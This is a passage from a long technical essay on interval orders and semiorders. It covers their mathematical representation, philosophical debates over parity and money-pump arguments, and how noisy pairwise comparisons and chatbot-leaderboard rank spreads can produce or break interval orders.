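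The proof turns a three-plus-one pattern into a two-plus-two pattern. Suppose that a ≻ b ≻ c and d is undecided against all three. Subtracting d from every item changes no comparison, so let d be 0. Subtracting a from both sides of a ≻ b gives 0 ≻ b − a. Now compare the pairs 0 ≻ b − a and b ≻ c:

- 0 is undecided against b and c by assumption.
- b is undecided against b − a, because adding a − b to both turns the comparison into a against 0.
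- c is undecided against b − a. If c ≻ b − a, then b ≻ c gives b ≻ b − a, and if b − a ≻ c, then 0 ≻ c. Both of these are already excluded.

No interval order contains these four items, so an interval order that respects addition can't contain the original pattern.

### Infinite sets and continuity

Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, survey the classical results for sets of any size. Two real functions L and U can represent any interval order on a countable set, but a single score with a constant threshold t may not be enough. For example, there could be an endless series of answers, each noticeably better than the one before, and one ideal answer noticeably better than all of them. With a constant threshold, the score rises by more than t at every step and eventually passes any number, so no score is left for the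 ideal answer. If the lengths of the intervals can vary, the answers in the series can have the points 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the ideal answer the point 2.

*A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) gives the general theorem, which requires a regularity condition on sequences and a separability condition. Separability means, roughly, that countably many items are enough to mark the differences between all the others.

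Intervals may also fail to represent preferences over an uncountable set. Suppose someone compares cars by safety and uses comfort only to break exact ties, and both vary continuously. At each level of safety, a more comfortable car is strictly better than a less comfortable one, so there must be a gap between the upper end of the worse car's interval and the lower end of the better car's. Gaps at different levels of safety can't overlap, and each contains a rational number. But there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many rational numbers, so intervals can't represent these preferences.

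Where two functions exist, they should ideally be continuous, so that a slight change to an item moves its endpoints only slightly. Bosi and Estevan (2024), in *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions*, show that an interval order has continuous endpoints if and only if it meets a separability condition of the kind just described and is weakly continuous. Weak continuity means that for every strict preference there is a pair of continuous functions that separates those two items and never contradicts the order elsewhere, though it may not separate other pairs.

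The last step of the proof combines countably many of these partial representations, with values between 0 and 1, into a complete one. It multiplies them by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately. When one item is strictly preferred, its lower end is at least as high as the other item's upper end in every partial representation and strictly higher in at least one, so it is strictly higher in the sum. The intervals of an undecided pair touch or overlap in every partial representation, so they also touch or overlap in the sum.

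Bosi and Estevan conclude that weak continuity alone guarantees that an interval order has two continuous endpoint functions on any second countable space. These are spaces where every open region can be built from a countable list of basic regions, and finite lists of real numbers form such a space. Debreu's theorem that a continuous weak order on a second countable space has a continuous score is the special case in which the two functions are equal. Reward models compute their scores from long lists of real numbers, so a model with two outputs could in principle approximate the endpoints of any weakly continuous interval order on those lists.

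Continuity is harder to achieve with a constant threshold. Debreu's method removes jumps in a score by closing gaps in its values. But if the threshold must stay constant, closing one gap also affects the points one threshold above and below it, and so on at each further threshold. Estevan solves the problem for bounded semiorders, which have no endless sequence of strictly better or strictly worse items.

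### Intervals for lotteries

A lottery gives each of several items with a known probability. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person's preferences among lotteries determine a score for each item, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The person prefers the lottery with the higher average score. The theory assumes that the preferences form a weak order and satisfy continuity and independence. Independence means that if p ≻ q, then mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery r, in the same proportions, preserves the preference.

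A constant threshold conflicts with the independence axiom. Suppose that p is two thresholds better than q, and that each is mixed with a 75 per cent chance of r. The difference falls to half a threshold, so the person no longer notices it. Koida cites Fishburn's 1968 result that a semiorder on lotteries is a weak order if it satisfies the standard independence axiom. A theory with thresholds therefore has to weaken independence.

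Vincke's *Linear Utility Functions on Semiordered Mixture Spaces* (1980) characterises utility functions for semiorders on sets that allow such mixing. Nakamura's *Expected utility with an interval ordered structure* (1988) treats interval orders and proves that two weaker independence axioms and a strong continuity axiom are necessary and sufficient for an expected utility with a threshold that is also an average over the prizes. In effect, each end of a lottery's interval is the average of the corresponding ends of its prizes' intervals.

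Much of independence survives this change. An undecided pair stays undecided after dilution, and a strict preference never reverses. If p ≻ q and p′ ≻ q′, then a mixture of p and p′ is better than the same mixture of q and q′. But a strict preference can disappear. If p and q each keep a share α of the mixture and r takes the rest, p ≻ q survives only if

$$\alpha\,[L(p)-U(q)] > (1-\alpha)\,[U(r)-L(r)].$$

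The interval rule compares r at its worst on one side with r at its best on the other, so r doesn't cancel even though it is the same on both sides. The wider the interval of r, the more easily it outweighs the difference between p and q. Someone who ignored r would keep the preference between p and q. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences Over Risky Alternatives* (2008) finds that several sure-thing axioms, which govern how far a person may ignore what two options share, are needed to guarantee a representation by utility intervals.

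In return, lotteries make the lengths of intervals measurable. Suppose the best item has the point 1 and the worst has the point 0. A lottery that gives the best item with probability π and the worst otherwise has the value π. The person prefers item d to this lottery when π is below L(d), prefers the lottery when π is above U(d), and is undecided in between. The undecided range is d's interval. If it runs from 0.2 to 0.7, and another item's interval runs from 0.5 to 0.6, the second interval is one fifth as long as the first. Under Nakamura's rule, this ratio is the same in every representation, unlike the ratios between intervals built from a list of preferences.

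Another drawback of this rule is that it makes a lottery no harder to judge than its prizes are on average. Koida describes a person who prefers a prize of x + 1 to a prize of x, but is undecided between either of them and an even chance of x − 50 or x + 100. A person who can tell each dollar from the next has a narrow interval for every sum, and the average of narrow intervals is also narrow. Under the rule, this person could be undecided between the lottery and at most a few neighbouring sums, whereas a real person might hesitate over a wide range of them.

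Giving only the lottery a long interval would represent Koida's example, but not if the person also sees that one lottery is better than another. A second lottery that pays one dollar more than the first in both cases is clearly better, just as x + 1 is clearly better than x. If the person is undecided between each lottery and each sure sum, the four options form a two-plus-two pattern, which no set of intervals can represent. Koida's model uses a threshold that depends on both options, so it can be small when one is better in every respect and large when each has its own advantages.

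### Partial and full overlap

An interval order treats all overlaps alike. The intervals [0, 5] and [4, 9] overlap, and so do [0, 9] and [4, 5], but in the first pair one item has both the higher lower end and the higher upper end. Ngo The and Tsoukiàs, in *Numerical representation of PQI interval orders*, use three relations to keep the two cases apart:

- **Strict preference (P):** x's interval lies wholly above y's.
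- **Weak preference (Q):** both ends of x's interval are higher than y's, but the intervals overlap.
- **Indifference (I):** one interval contains the other.

They interpret weak preference as hesitation between a strict preference and indifference.

An ordinary interval order sometimes determines the kind of overlap on its own. In every representation of the five-item example, both ends of c's interval are higher than d's, and d's interval contains b's. For the other two undecided pairs, either kind of overlap is possible. For instance, c's interval can contain e's, or e's can extend above c's. The extra detail in a PQI interval order comes from additional answers, since it requires the person to say which pairs involve hesitation.

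Those answers can still leave the interval lengths largely undetermined. Ngo The and Tsoukiàs consider three items, where a is weakly preferred to b, and c is indifferent to both. Let a have the interval [1, 2] and b have [0, 1]. Then c can be the single point 1, which lies inside both, or the interval [0, 2], which contains both. The same answers allow c to be the most precisely valued item or the least. This is also why a PQI interval order may have no representation that makes every endpoint as small as possible, whereas an ordinary interval order on a finite set always has one. If the analyst specifies which interval contains the other in each indifferent pair, such a representation does exist, and fast algorithms can find it.

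Changing the rule for strict preference changes what two numbers per item can represent. In *Preferences On Intervals*, Öztürk and Tsoukiàs discuss an alternative rule under which x is preferred to y whenever both ends of x's interval are higher than those of y's, even if the intervals overlap. This rule can represent the preferences among the birthday poems and speeches, which no interval order could. Suppose the poems a and b have the intervals [1, 9] and [0, 8], and the speeches c and d have [4, 6] and [3, 5]. Then a ≻ b and c ≻ d, and the other four pairs are undecided because each poem's interval contains both speeches' intervals. But the two poems now count as clearly different although their intervals almost coincide, so an overlap no longer means that the person can't tell two items apart.

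A third number for each item allows more such distinctions. Öztürk, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2009), in *Representing preferences using intervals*, count six ways two ordinary intervals can lie relative to each other if no endpoints coincide, and twenty if each interval also has an intermediate point. They consider only rules under which raising an item relative to another can't cancel a preference for it.

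One such structure, the double-threshold order, keeps the usual rule for strict preference but adds a weak preference for x over y when x's lower end is above y's intermediate point but not above its upper end. Suppose y runs from 0 to 10 with an intermediate point of 4, and x runs from 6 to 8. In a PQI interval order, x and y would be indifferent because y's interval contains x's. In the double-threshold order, x is weakly preferred, which makes sense if 4 is the best guess at y's value. But the intermediate point affects only weak preferences, so it can't be inferred from the answers of people who had no way to express one.

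## What does an overlap mean, and are such preferences rational?

Overlapping intervals show that a person has ranked neither item above the other, but not why. If the person lacks information, more information may let them rank the items. If the items really have no order, all the person can do is pick one, and it is unclear whether either pick could be a mistake.

### Three readings of an overlap

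In Luce's coffee example, an overlap is a limit of perception. Tasting the cups again won't help, though a finer instrument would shorten every interval. The drinker can't taste one slight improvement to a cup, but enough of them add up to a difference the drinker can taste. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that people can sometimes detect a difference indirectly. Suppose a cup with one lump of sugar tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two lumps tastes the same as the cup with three. The drinker can then tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart by comparing each with the three-lump cup.

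An overlap can also mean that each item has an exact value that the judge doesn't know. A buyer might think that one house is worth between $300,000 and $400,000 and another between $350,000 and $450,000. A surveyor's report would narrow both ranges, and complete information would show which house is worth more, or that they are worth the same.

Intervals of this kind can fail to rank small improvements. A new boiler that adds 1,000 dollars to the house's value changes the first range to 301,000–401,000. This overlaps the old range, so the interval rule doesn't decide between the house with the boiler and the house without it, although the buyer knows which is better. Two separate ranges don't show that the boiler adds 1,000 dollars whatever the house is worth.

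Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, defends a different reading. She holds that two items can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, and she calls such items "on a par". Typically each is better in some respects, as with two very different careers. Chang argues that these are not cases of ignorance, in which one of the three usual relations holds but nobody knows which, or of vagueness, in which the items lie on the borderline of a usual relation. If she is right, complete information would leave the pair undecided, and so would a slight improvement to either item.

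Philosophers often support this claim with the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz (2010), in *Om värderelationer*, supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the better artist. He then imagines a Mozart who lived a little longer and composed another requiem or a couple more operas. This Mozart would be slightly better than the real one, but still not better than Michelangelo. If the real Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, any improvement would have made Mozart better than Michelangelo, so they are not equally good.

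The argument rules out exact equality but not limited perception, which produces the same pattern of answers in the example of the three cups of coffee. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which arguments of this form reveal incomplete preferences. They find that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and suggest that there may be one only if the underlying preference is complete, so that every undecided pair counts as indifference.

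### Gert's permissible strengths of preference

The philosopher Joshua Gert tried to explain parity with intervals. As Chang reports his proposal, one item is better than another if choosing the other would be a mistake. An item's interval contains the strengths of preference that a person may rationally have for it. Suppose these strengths run from 3 to 6 for a seaside holiday and from 5 to 8 for a mountain holiday. One person may value the seaside at 6 and the mountains at 5, and another may value them at 3 and 8, without either making a mistake. A holiday with the range 9 to 10 is better than both, because its lowest permissible strength exceeds the highest for either of the others. Gert's condition for "better" is therefore the interval rule, L(x) > U(y).

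Under this model, there is no exact value to discover. The model explains why reasonable people can disagree about some pairs but not others, and does so more directly than limited perception or ignorance does.

Chang objects that the rule mishandles equality. An item and its exact twin are equally good and have the same interval. But identical intervals overlap, and under Gert's rule overlapping items are not equally good. This objection matters only if the intervals are supposed to distinguish equality from parity. An ordinary interval order does not distinguish them and ranks neither twin above the other.

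Her other objection applies directly to interval orders. If a pair x and y is undecided and x's upper end is at least as high as y's, then anything better than x has an interval wholly above x's, and therefore wholly above y's. So any improvement to x makes it better than y. But if x and y are on a par, a slight improvement to either should leave the pair undecided.

### Two careers and a small raise

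In *Value relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) finds Gert's basic idea attractive but his intervals inadequate, partly because "better than" need not be an interval order. For example, let k be a career as a clarinettist, l a career as a lawyer, and k⁺ and l⁺ the same careers with 500 dollars more a year. Everyone should agree that k⁺ ≻ k and l⁺ ≻ l. But someone who can't decide between music and law will hardly change their mind for 500 dollars, so every pair of one music career and one law career stays undecided.

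This is the two-plus-two pattern, which no intervals can represent. If intervals represent both raises as real improvements, at least one of the raises must also be enough to decide the choice between music and law.

The difficulty comes from treating each item's range separately. Under Gert's rule, a person could, in effect, pick any number from each interval. If the intervals for k and k⁺ overlap, the person could value the clarinet career more without the raise than with it. That would be irrational, however wide the range of reasonable attitudes to music. The same problem arose with ignorance in the example of the house with the new boiler, so the two-plus-two pattern alone is not evidence of parity.

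Rabinowicz also objects that intervals cannot represent incomparability, where no preference between two items would be appropriate. Every item in Gert's model has permissible strengths on one common scale, so if two intervals overlap, a person can always compare a number from one with a number from the other. Chang likewise concludes that intervals can represent neither parity nor incomparability.

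She reaches this conclusion after considering another rule, the Pareto Interval Rule. Like the rule that represented the birthday poems and speeches, it compares both ends of the intervals, but it lets the better item's interval share one end with the other's. Two items are on a par only if one interval extends beyond the other at both ends. This rule can represent the four careers, and Chang proves that it is the only interval rule that meets her conditions for parity.

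She then offers a counterexample. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par for taste, and that a mixture of any two is better than either of its ingredients but not better than the third juice. The intervals of three items on a par must be nested, such as [0, 9], [2, 7] and [4, 5]. Anything better than both the widest and the narrowest has a lower end of at least 4 and an upper end of at least 9, so it is also better than the middle one. The mixture of the juices with the widest and narrowest intervals would therefore be better than the third juice, which contradicts the supposition.

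The strength of this argument depends on whether people's tastes follow the pattern. The career example is more convincing, because few people would deny that the same job is better with more pay. Gert has since accepted that his original model had serious formal problems and has offered an improved one.

### A set of rankings

Rabinowicz keeps Gert's idea of permissible preferences but replaces the intervals with a set of permissible rankings. One item is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. Two rankings are enough for the careers:

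- k⁺, k, l⁺, l
- l⁺, l, k⁺, k

Both rankings put each career with the raise above the same career without it, but they order music and law differently in every comparison between the two. Because each ranking covers all the items together, no permissible ranking has to put k above k⁺.

If the permissible orderings can leave some pairs unranked, the model can also distinguish parity from incomparability. When two items are on a par, some permissible orderings rank one higher and some rank the other higher. When they are incomparable, no permissible ordering ranks them. An interval order represents both cases as overlaps.

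A set of rankings takes more information to describe than a set of intervals. Intervals take two numbers per item, however many items there are. The juices and their mixtures need three rankings. To leave pineapple juice undecided against the apple-orange mixture, at least one ranking must put the juice higher, and the same applies to the other two juices. No ranking can do this for two juices at once. Suppose one put pineapple above apple-orange and apple above orange-pineapple. Because each mixture ranks above the juices in it, apple-orange would be above apple and orange-pineapple above pineapple, so pineapple would have to rank above itself. By the same argument, ten juices and ten mixtures that each leave out a different juice need ten rankings.

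The rankings are also hard to recover from data. Adding the ranking k⁺, l⁺, k, l to the two above leaves every comparison unchanged, so we can't tell from a record of which careers a person considers better whether that ranking is permissible. Using sets of rankings is also hard to refute, because every irreflexive and transitive preference on a finite set has some set of rankings that represents it, whereas intervals at least exclude the two-plus-two pattern.

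In *Value relations revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz acknowledges several objections to his 2008 account and hopes to avoid them by reinterpreting what a preference is.

### Choosing from a menu

Someone with a score for every item can choose one with the highest score. If some pairs are undecided, the natural counterpart is to choose any undominated item. An item is undominated if no available item is strictly preferred to it. Gustafsson calls this way of choosing the Maximization Rule.

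A finite menu always has an undominated item if strict preference has no cycles. To find one, we can start with any item and keep moving to an available item that is strictly preferred to the current one. Without cycles, the search can't return to an item it has left, so it must stop, and it can stop only at an undominated item.

Intervals make the search unnecessary, because the undominated items are exactly those whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end on the menu. In the earlier five-item example, the intervals were a = [0, 0], b = [1, 1], c = [2, 3], d = [0, 2] and e = [3, 3]. The highest lower end is 3, so c and e are undominated. If e is unavailable, the highest lower end falls to 2, so c and d are undominated.

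This rule can treat two undecided items differently when the menu grows. If only b and d are available, both are undominated, but adding c eliminates b and not d. With a score, two items that tie for best on a small menu either both remain best on a larger one or both drop out.

Economists describe such behaviour with a choice function, which lists the acceptable items on each menu. Interval orders produce a recognisable pattern in this function. If an item on both menus S and T is acceptable on S but not on T, then the highest lower end on T must be higher than the one on S. Any item on both menus that is acceptable on T must therefore also be acceptable on S.

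The career choices break this rule. The person rejects k and finds l acceptable when the menu is k⁺, k and l, but rejects l and finds k acceptable when it is l⁺, l and k. A researcher can therefore discover that no intervals fit by recording only the acceptable items on each menu, without asking about pairs.

### Swapping along a chain

A person who chooses an undominated item from each menu can still end up worse off over a series of choices. Suppose that a person prefers a to c (a ≻ c) but is undecided between b and each of the others, as with the middle one of three cups. The person starts with a, and a trader offers to swap it for b, then b for c. Both swaps seem acceptable, but they leave the person with c, which they like less than a. The trader can then sell a back for a small payment and begin again.

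Philosophers call this a money pump. The classic version uses a cycle of strict preferences, so the person actively wants each swap. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic version therefore does not cover other failures of transitivity. To condemn a chain of undecided pairs, a critic needs further premises. Gustafsson's work supplies these:

1. A person may choose either item of an undecided pair.
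2. What a person may choose depends only on the options still open, not on options already given up.
3. If a person's beliefs and preferences are rational and no single choice is irrational, the series of choices is not irrational either.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for nothing.
5. If preferences force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the trader is to appear.

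Premises 1 and 2 permit both swaps. If the preferences are rational, premise 3 permits the whole series. Now suppose c is a with a small sum of money taken away. The person has then paid for something that was free, so premise 4 applies to the series. Therefore, either the preferences are irrational or one of the premises is false.

One reply is that premise 1 permits the swaps but doesn't require them. The person can decline, so the chain doesn't force a loss and premise 5 does not apply. Gustafsson agrees that such a scheme is a poor way to exploit people. The person may stop at b, and then the trader has only exchanged b for a. But a person who accepts both swaps has still lost, and anyone defending the preferences has to explain which step was wrong.

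According to Chang, the second swap was wrong. In her example, a person who has chosen b over a⁺ may no longer choose a over b, although someone who had never turned down a⁺ could. More generally, a person can refuse every item worse than one already given up. The current item is then never worse than an earlier one, and keeping it is always allowed. Chang considers this dependence on past choices distinctive of parity. Items of equal value never require it, since any series of swaps among them ends with something as good as the first.

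Her answer denies premise 2, and Gustafsson replies that a⁺ is a sunk cost. He sees no reason why having given it up should matter once it is unavailable. This reply is stronger against someone who violates a strict preference than against someone who follows Chang's rule, because the preference between b and a is undecided, so refusing a never means taking the less preferred option. Gustafsson grants the same about a similar policy, following an earlier plan unless one prefers to depart from it. If rationality required that policy, it would block his argument that preferences must be complete. He rejects the requirement because he can't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan when neither option is preferred.

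The person can also look ahead and keep premise 2. Swapping a for b leads to a choice between b and c. Neither is better than a, and c is worse. Gustafsson concludes that a rational person would refuse the first swap as a precaution. This stops the chain without relying on the past, and anyone whose preferences form an interval order can do it.

### A pump built from precaution

Gustafsson then uses the precaution itself to build a pump that forces payment. Suppose someone holds a clarinet post and can't decide between it and a law post, even if either costs a dollar or two. A trader announces four offers in advance. Accepting one ends the matter, and refusing leads to the next:

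1. Pay one dollar and keep the clarinet post.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the clarinet post.
3. Exchange the clarinet post for the law post.
4. Exchange the clarinet post for the law post and pay one dollar.

Refusing all four leaves the person with the clarinet post for nothing.

The person reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which is an undecided pair and could go either way. Refusing the third offer might therefore lead to paying a dollar for the law post, and can't lead to anything better than getting it free, so precaution requires accepting the third offer. The second offer then amounts to a choice between paying two dollars for the clarinet post and taking the law post, which is another undecided pair. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to paying two dollars instead of one, and can't lead to anything preferable to paying one, so the person accepts it and pays a dollar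 for a post that was free.

A critic can answer that refusing all four offers is easy and never involves taking the less preferred of the available options. It seems odd to pay for protection against one's own later choices when nothing will compel one to make them badly. Gustafsson derives the precautionary rule from premises 2 and 3, together with the claim that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the person later does. If past plans can bear on an undecided choice, the derivation fails. *There are no coherence theorems* examines the use of such arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms of rational choice. It stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems, since their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions, and it considers one of the crucial ones likely false.

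Someone whose preferences form an interval order doesn't need this defence, because the pump requires a two-plus-two pattern, which an interval order rules out. In that pattern, the clarinet post is better than the same post less two dollars, the law post is better than the same post less one dollar, and every comparison between music and law is undecided. But if intervals represent the person's preferences for money, and the clarinet post is undecided against the law post less a dollar, then the free law post is strictly better than the clarinet post less a dollar. The person therefore refuses to pay, takes the law post and loses nothing.

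Gustafsson rules out this way around the argument with another premise. If a pair stays undecided when one item becomes slightly worse, he thinks it should also stay undecided under some slight worsening of the other. His reason is that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should work in both directions. Interval orders violate this symmetry. For careers, this is a serious problem, because it brings back the implausible result that a small difference in pay can settle the choice between music and law. There is less reason to expect symmetry for coffee, where an undecided pair shows only that the drinker can't taste the difference.

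### Gambles and small payments

Gustafsson has two further arguments that apply when people are indifferent between options rather than unable to compare them. One starts, as before, with a person who prefers a to c (a ≻ c) but is indifferent between b and each of them. Let a⁻ be a minus a payment small enough that a⁻ ≻ c. If any payment breaks an indifference, then b ≻ a⁻. Let b⁻ be b minus an even smaller payment, so that b⁻ ≻ a⁻ still holds. Since the person is indifferent between b and c, c ≻ b⁻, and the result is a cycle, c ≻ b⁻ ≻ a⁻ ≻ c.

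The argument assumes that someone indifferent between two options stops being indifferent if either one requires any payment, which is false for a person with a threshold. In Gustafsson's example, someone is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remains indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. He concedes that the assumption takes part of the conclusion for granted. He replies that this kind of indifference is open to a version of the precaution pump, but as shown above, that pump needs a pattern that interval orders exclude.

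His other argument uses gambles. Mongin calls an earlier version, from 2010, the most interesting attempt to extend the money pump beyond cycles. Exactly one of three events will happen, and each gamble gives a different prize in each event:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | a | c | b |
| G₂ | c | b | a |
| G₃ | b | a | c |

G₁ gives a better prize than G₂ in event 1, and the person is indifferent between their prizes in the other two events. Gustafsson's dominance principle therefore requires the person to prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, the person must prefer G₂ to G₃ because of event 3, and G₃ to G₁ because of event 2. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the classic objection applies. Looking ahead may not help, since *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) constructs a pump for people with cyclic preferences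 who look ahead.

The dominance principle is the weak point. If the three events are equally likely, all three gambles offer a one-in-three chance of each prize, so someone who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities has no reason to prefer one gamble to another. Under Nakamura's averaging rule, all three gambles have the same interval, so every pair is undecided. A defender of interval orders can therefore keep the chain and reject the dominance principle, arguing that an indifference in one event may hide a difference large enough to offset an advantage in another.

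## When do noisy comparisons produce an interval order?

The axioms apply to a settled list of decided and undecided pairs, so a researcher with noisy answers needs a rule that turns answer frequencies, or scores fitted to them, into strict preferences. Many such rules have a common form. Each item x has an estimated score m(x), and a counts as better than b when

m(a) − m(b) > t(a, b),

where t(a, b) is the gap that the rule requires for that pair.

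These preferences always form an interval order if the required gap is a sum of two non-negative amounts, h(a) + h(b), one for each item. The condition then becomes m(a) − h(a) > m(b) + h(b), which is the interval rule with ends m(x) − h(x) and m(x) + h(x). If every item has the same h, the result is a semiorder. If the required gap doesn't split in this way, a two-plus-two pattern may appear.

### A cut-off on the win probability

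One rule counts a as better than b only if the probability of choosing a over b exceeds some cut-off λ of at least one half. In the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is a logistic function of r(a) − r(b). Solving for the gap shows that P(a ≻ b) > λ exactly when

$$r(a)-r(b) > \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every pair, so the rule gives a semiorder. The threshold is 0.41 for λ = 0.6, 1.10 for λ = 0.75 and 2.20 for λ = 0.9. Chess ratings express the same scores in different units. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives a conversion that makes a threshold of 1.10 about 191 rating points.

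Suppose three answers score 1.6, 0.8 and 0. People choose each answer over the one below it 69 per cent of the time, and the first over the last 83 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.75, only the pair of first and last answers is decided, as with the three cups of coffee. With λ = 0.5, all three pairs are decided and the semiorder becomes a weak order.

A weaker condition than the logistic curve, strong stochastic transitivity, is enough. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this condition. If a wins at least half of its comparisons with b, and b wins at least half of its comparisons with c, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. So if a wins at least half of its comparisons with b, it also does at least as well as b against any third item.

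This is enough to prove the interval condition. Suppose a beats b, and c beats d, more often than the cut-off. If a wins at least half its comparisons with c, it does at least as well as c against d, so a beats d more often than the cut-off. Otherwise, c does at least as well as a against b, so c beats b more often than the cut-off. A similar argument proves the extra axiom for semiorders.

The condition can fail when similar items are easier to compare. Suppose two recipes each come in a clear and a clumsy version. Readers choose the clear version over the clumsy one 90 per cent of the time when both are for the same recipe, but only 60 per cent of the time when the recipes differ. They split evenly between the two clear versions and between the two clumsy ones. With λ = 0.75, the two versions of each recipe are the only decided pairs, and they form a two-plus-two pattern. These frequencies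 still satisfy moderate transitivity, the weaker condition from the first section.

An undecided pair here means only that readers split more evenly than three to one. Each reader may waver, or half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other. The difference matters for models based on probability distributions over orders. The researcher chose the threshold and could have used 0.7 or 0.8 instead, so the length of the intervals doesn't measure anything about the readers.

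### Separate intervals and difference tests

A score estimated from a limited number of answers has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the researcher collected the data again. Researchers often draw an interval that extends k standard errors on each side of the estimate. With k = 1.96, this is the usual 95 per cent confidence interval.

If the researcher decides a pair only when the items' separate intervals don't overlap, the required gap is k[s(a) + s(b)], where s(x) is the standard error of item x. This gap is a sum of one amount per item, so the result is always an interval order.

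Statisticians usually test the difference directly instead. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of s(a)² + s(b)², so the required gap is

$$k\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}.$$

This can't be split into a separate amount for each item. Suppose the estimates are 1.5 for a, 0 for b, 0.8 for c and 0.7 for d. The standard errors are 1 for a and b and 0.01 for c and d, and k is 1.

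| Pair | Gap between estimates | Gap required by the difference test | Gap required by separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| c, d | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| a, c | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| a, d | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| c, b | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| d, b | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The difference test gives a ≻ b and c ≻ d and leaves the other four pairs undecided. No set of intervals can represent this result. Comparing a separate interval for each item gives only c ≻ d, because the intervals for a and b, [0.5, 2.5] and [−1, 1], overlap.

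The failure occurs because the difference test requires a different total gap for each way of pairing the items. The gaps for (a, b) and (c, d) add up to 1.6, as do the gaps for (a, d) and (c, b), because both sums contain the same four estimates. But the test requires a total of only 1.43 for the first two pairs and 2.00 for the other two, so 1.6 can be enough for the first two and not for the others. Separate intervals require a total of 2.02 for either pairing. If a ≻ b and c ≻ d both held under that rule, the total gap would exceed 2.02, so at least one of (a, d) and (c, b) would also be decided.

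Difference tests produce transitive preferences, so only two-plus-two patterns can prevent an interval order. The standard error of a − c is at most the sum of the standard errors of a − b and b − c, by the triangle inequality. If the gaps from a to b and from b to c both pass the test, the gap from a to c therefore passes too.

Requiring separate intervals is more cautious than using the difference test, because the standard error of a difference never exceeds s(a) + s(b), whether or not the errors are independent. Any pair with separate intervals therefore passes the difference test, but some pairs that pass the test have overlapping intervals. If two independent estimates have the same standard error s, the 95 per cent test requires a gap of 2.77s, while separate 95 per cent intervals require 3.92s. When the true scores are equal, the test gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time,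 compared with about 0.6 per cent for separate intervals. However, requiring separate intervals misses more real differences.

Bradley–Terry scores create a further problem because the analyst has to set their zero by convention. Ameli and colleagues make the scores average zero and cite an earlier Chatbot Arena paper that fixed one model's score instead.

The convention for setting the scale's zero doesn't affect a test of the difference between two items, but it can change whether their individual intervals overlap. Suppose there are three items, a, b and c, and the difference between any two has a standard error of 1.41. If the scores are set to average zero, each has a standard error of 0.82, so intervals extending one standard error on each side separate a and b when the gap between their scores exceeds 1.63. If the analyst instead fixes c at zero, c's interval is a single point, but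 a and b each have a standard error of 1.41, and their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2.83.

### How a chatbot leaderboard uses overlap

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks language models using visitors' votes. The ranking software it released in December 2025 fits Bradley–Terry scores and gives each model a 95 per cent confidence interval. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site used to estimate the intervals by resampling the votes many times, but now calculates them from a formula.

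The current ranking rule dates from November 2025. Arena gives each model a unique raw rank, based on its score alone, and a rank spread:

- **Best rank:** one plus the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end.
- **Worst rank:** one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

The site's help page still lists the two columns in 2026. Before the change, LMArena reported only the best rank, which favoured new models because they had fewer votes and therefore wider intervals. In its example of the new rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score, but three Claude models also have rank spreads that include first place.

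In an interval order, a model's best rank is one plus the number of models that beat it. Its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number it beats, unless two endpoints coincide. The rank spread therefore shows the model's losses and wins separately, which a single score cannot do.

Arena counts two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals don't. Suppose there are three models:

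| Model | Score interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1295 to 1305 | 1 to 2 |
| b | 1275 to 1285 | 2 to 3 |
| c | 1270 to 1310 | 1 to 3 |

The whole interval for a lies above the one for b, but both models could have rank 2, so the rule counts them as tied. Without c, a could only have rank 1 and b only rank 2, so they would not be tied. Adding a model with few votes can therefore create a tie between two established models without any new information about either.

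If neither a nor b beats the other, their rank spreads always share at least one place. No model can both beat a and lose to b, since b would then beat a, and this leaves enough places for the two spreads to overlap. The rank spreads are also intervals, so they define an interval order of their own, with fewer decided pairs than the score intervals give.

If every true score lies inside its interval, every true rank lies inside its rank spread. But a 95 per cent interval misses the true score 5 per cent of the time, so on a leaderboard of 200 models about ten intervals would miss. A rank spread built from such intervals therefore isn't guaranteed to contain the true rank 95 per cent of the time.

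### Two models of ties

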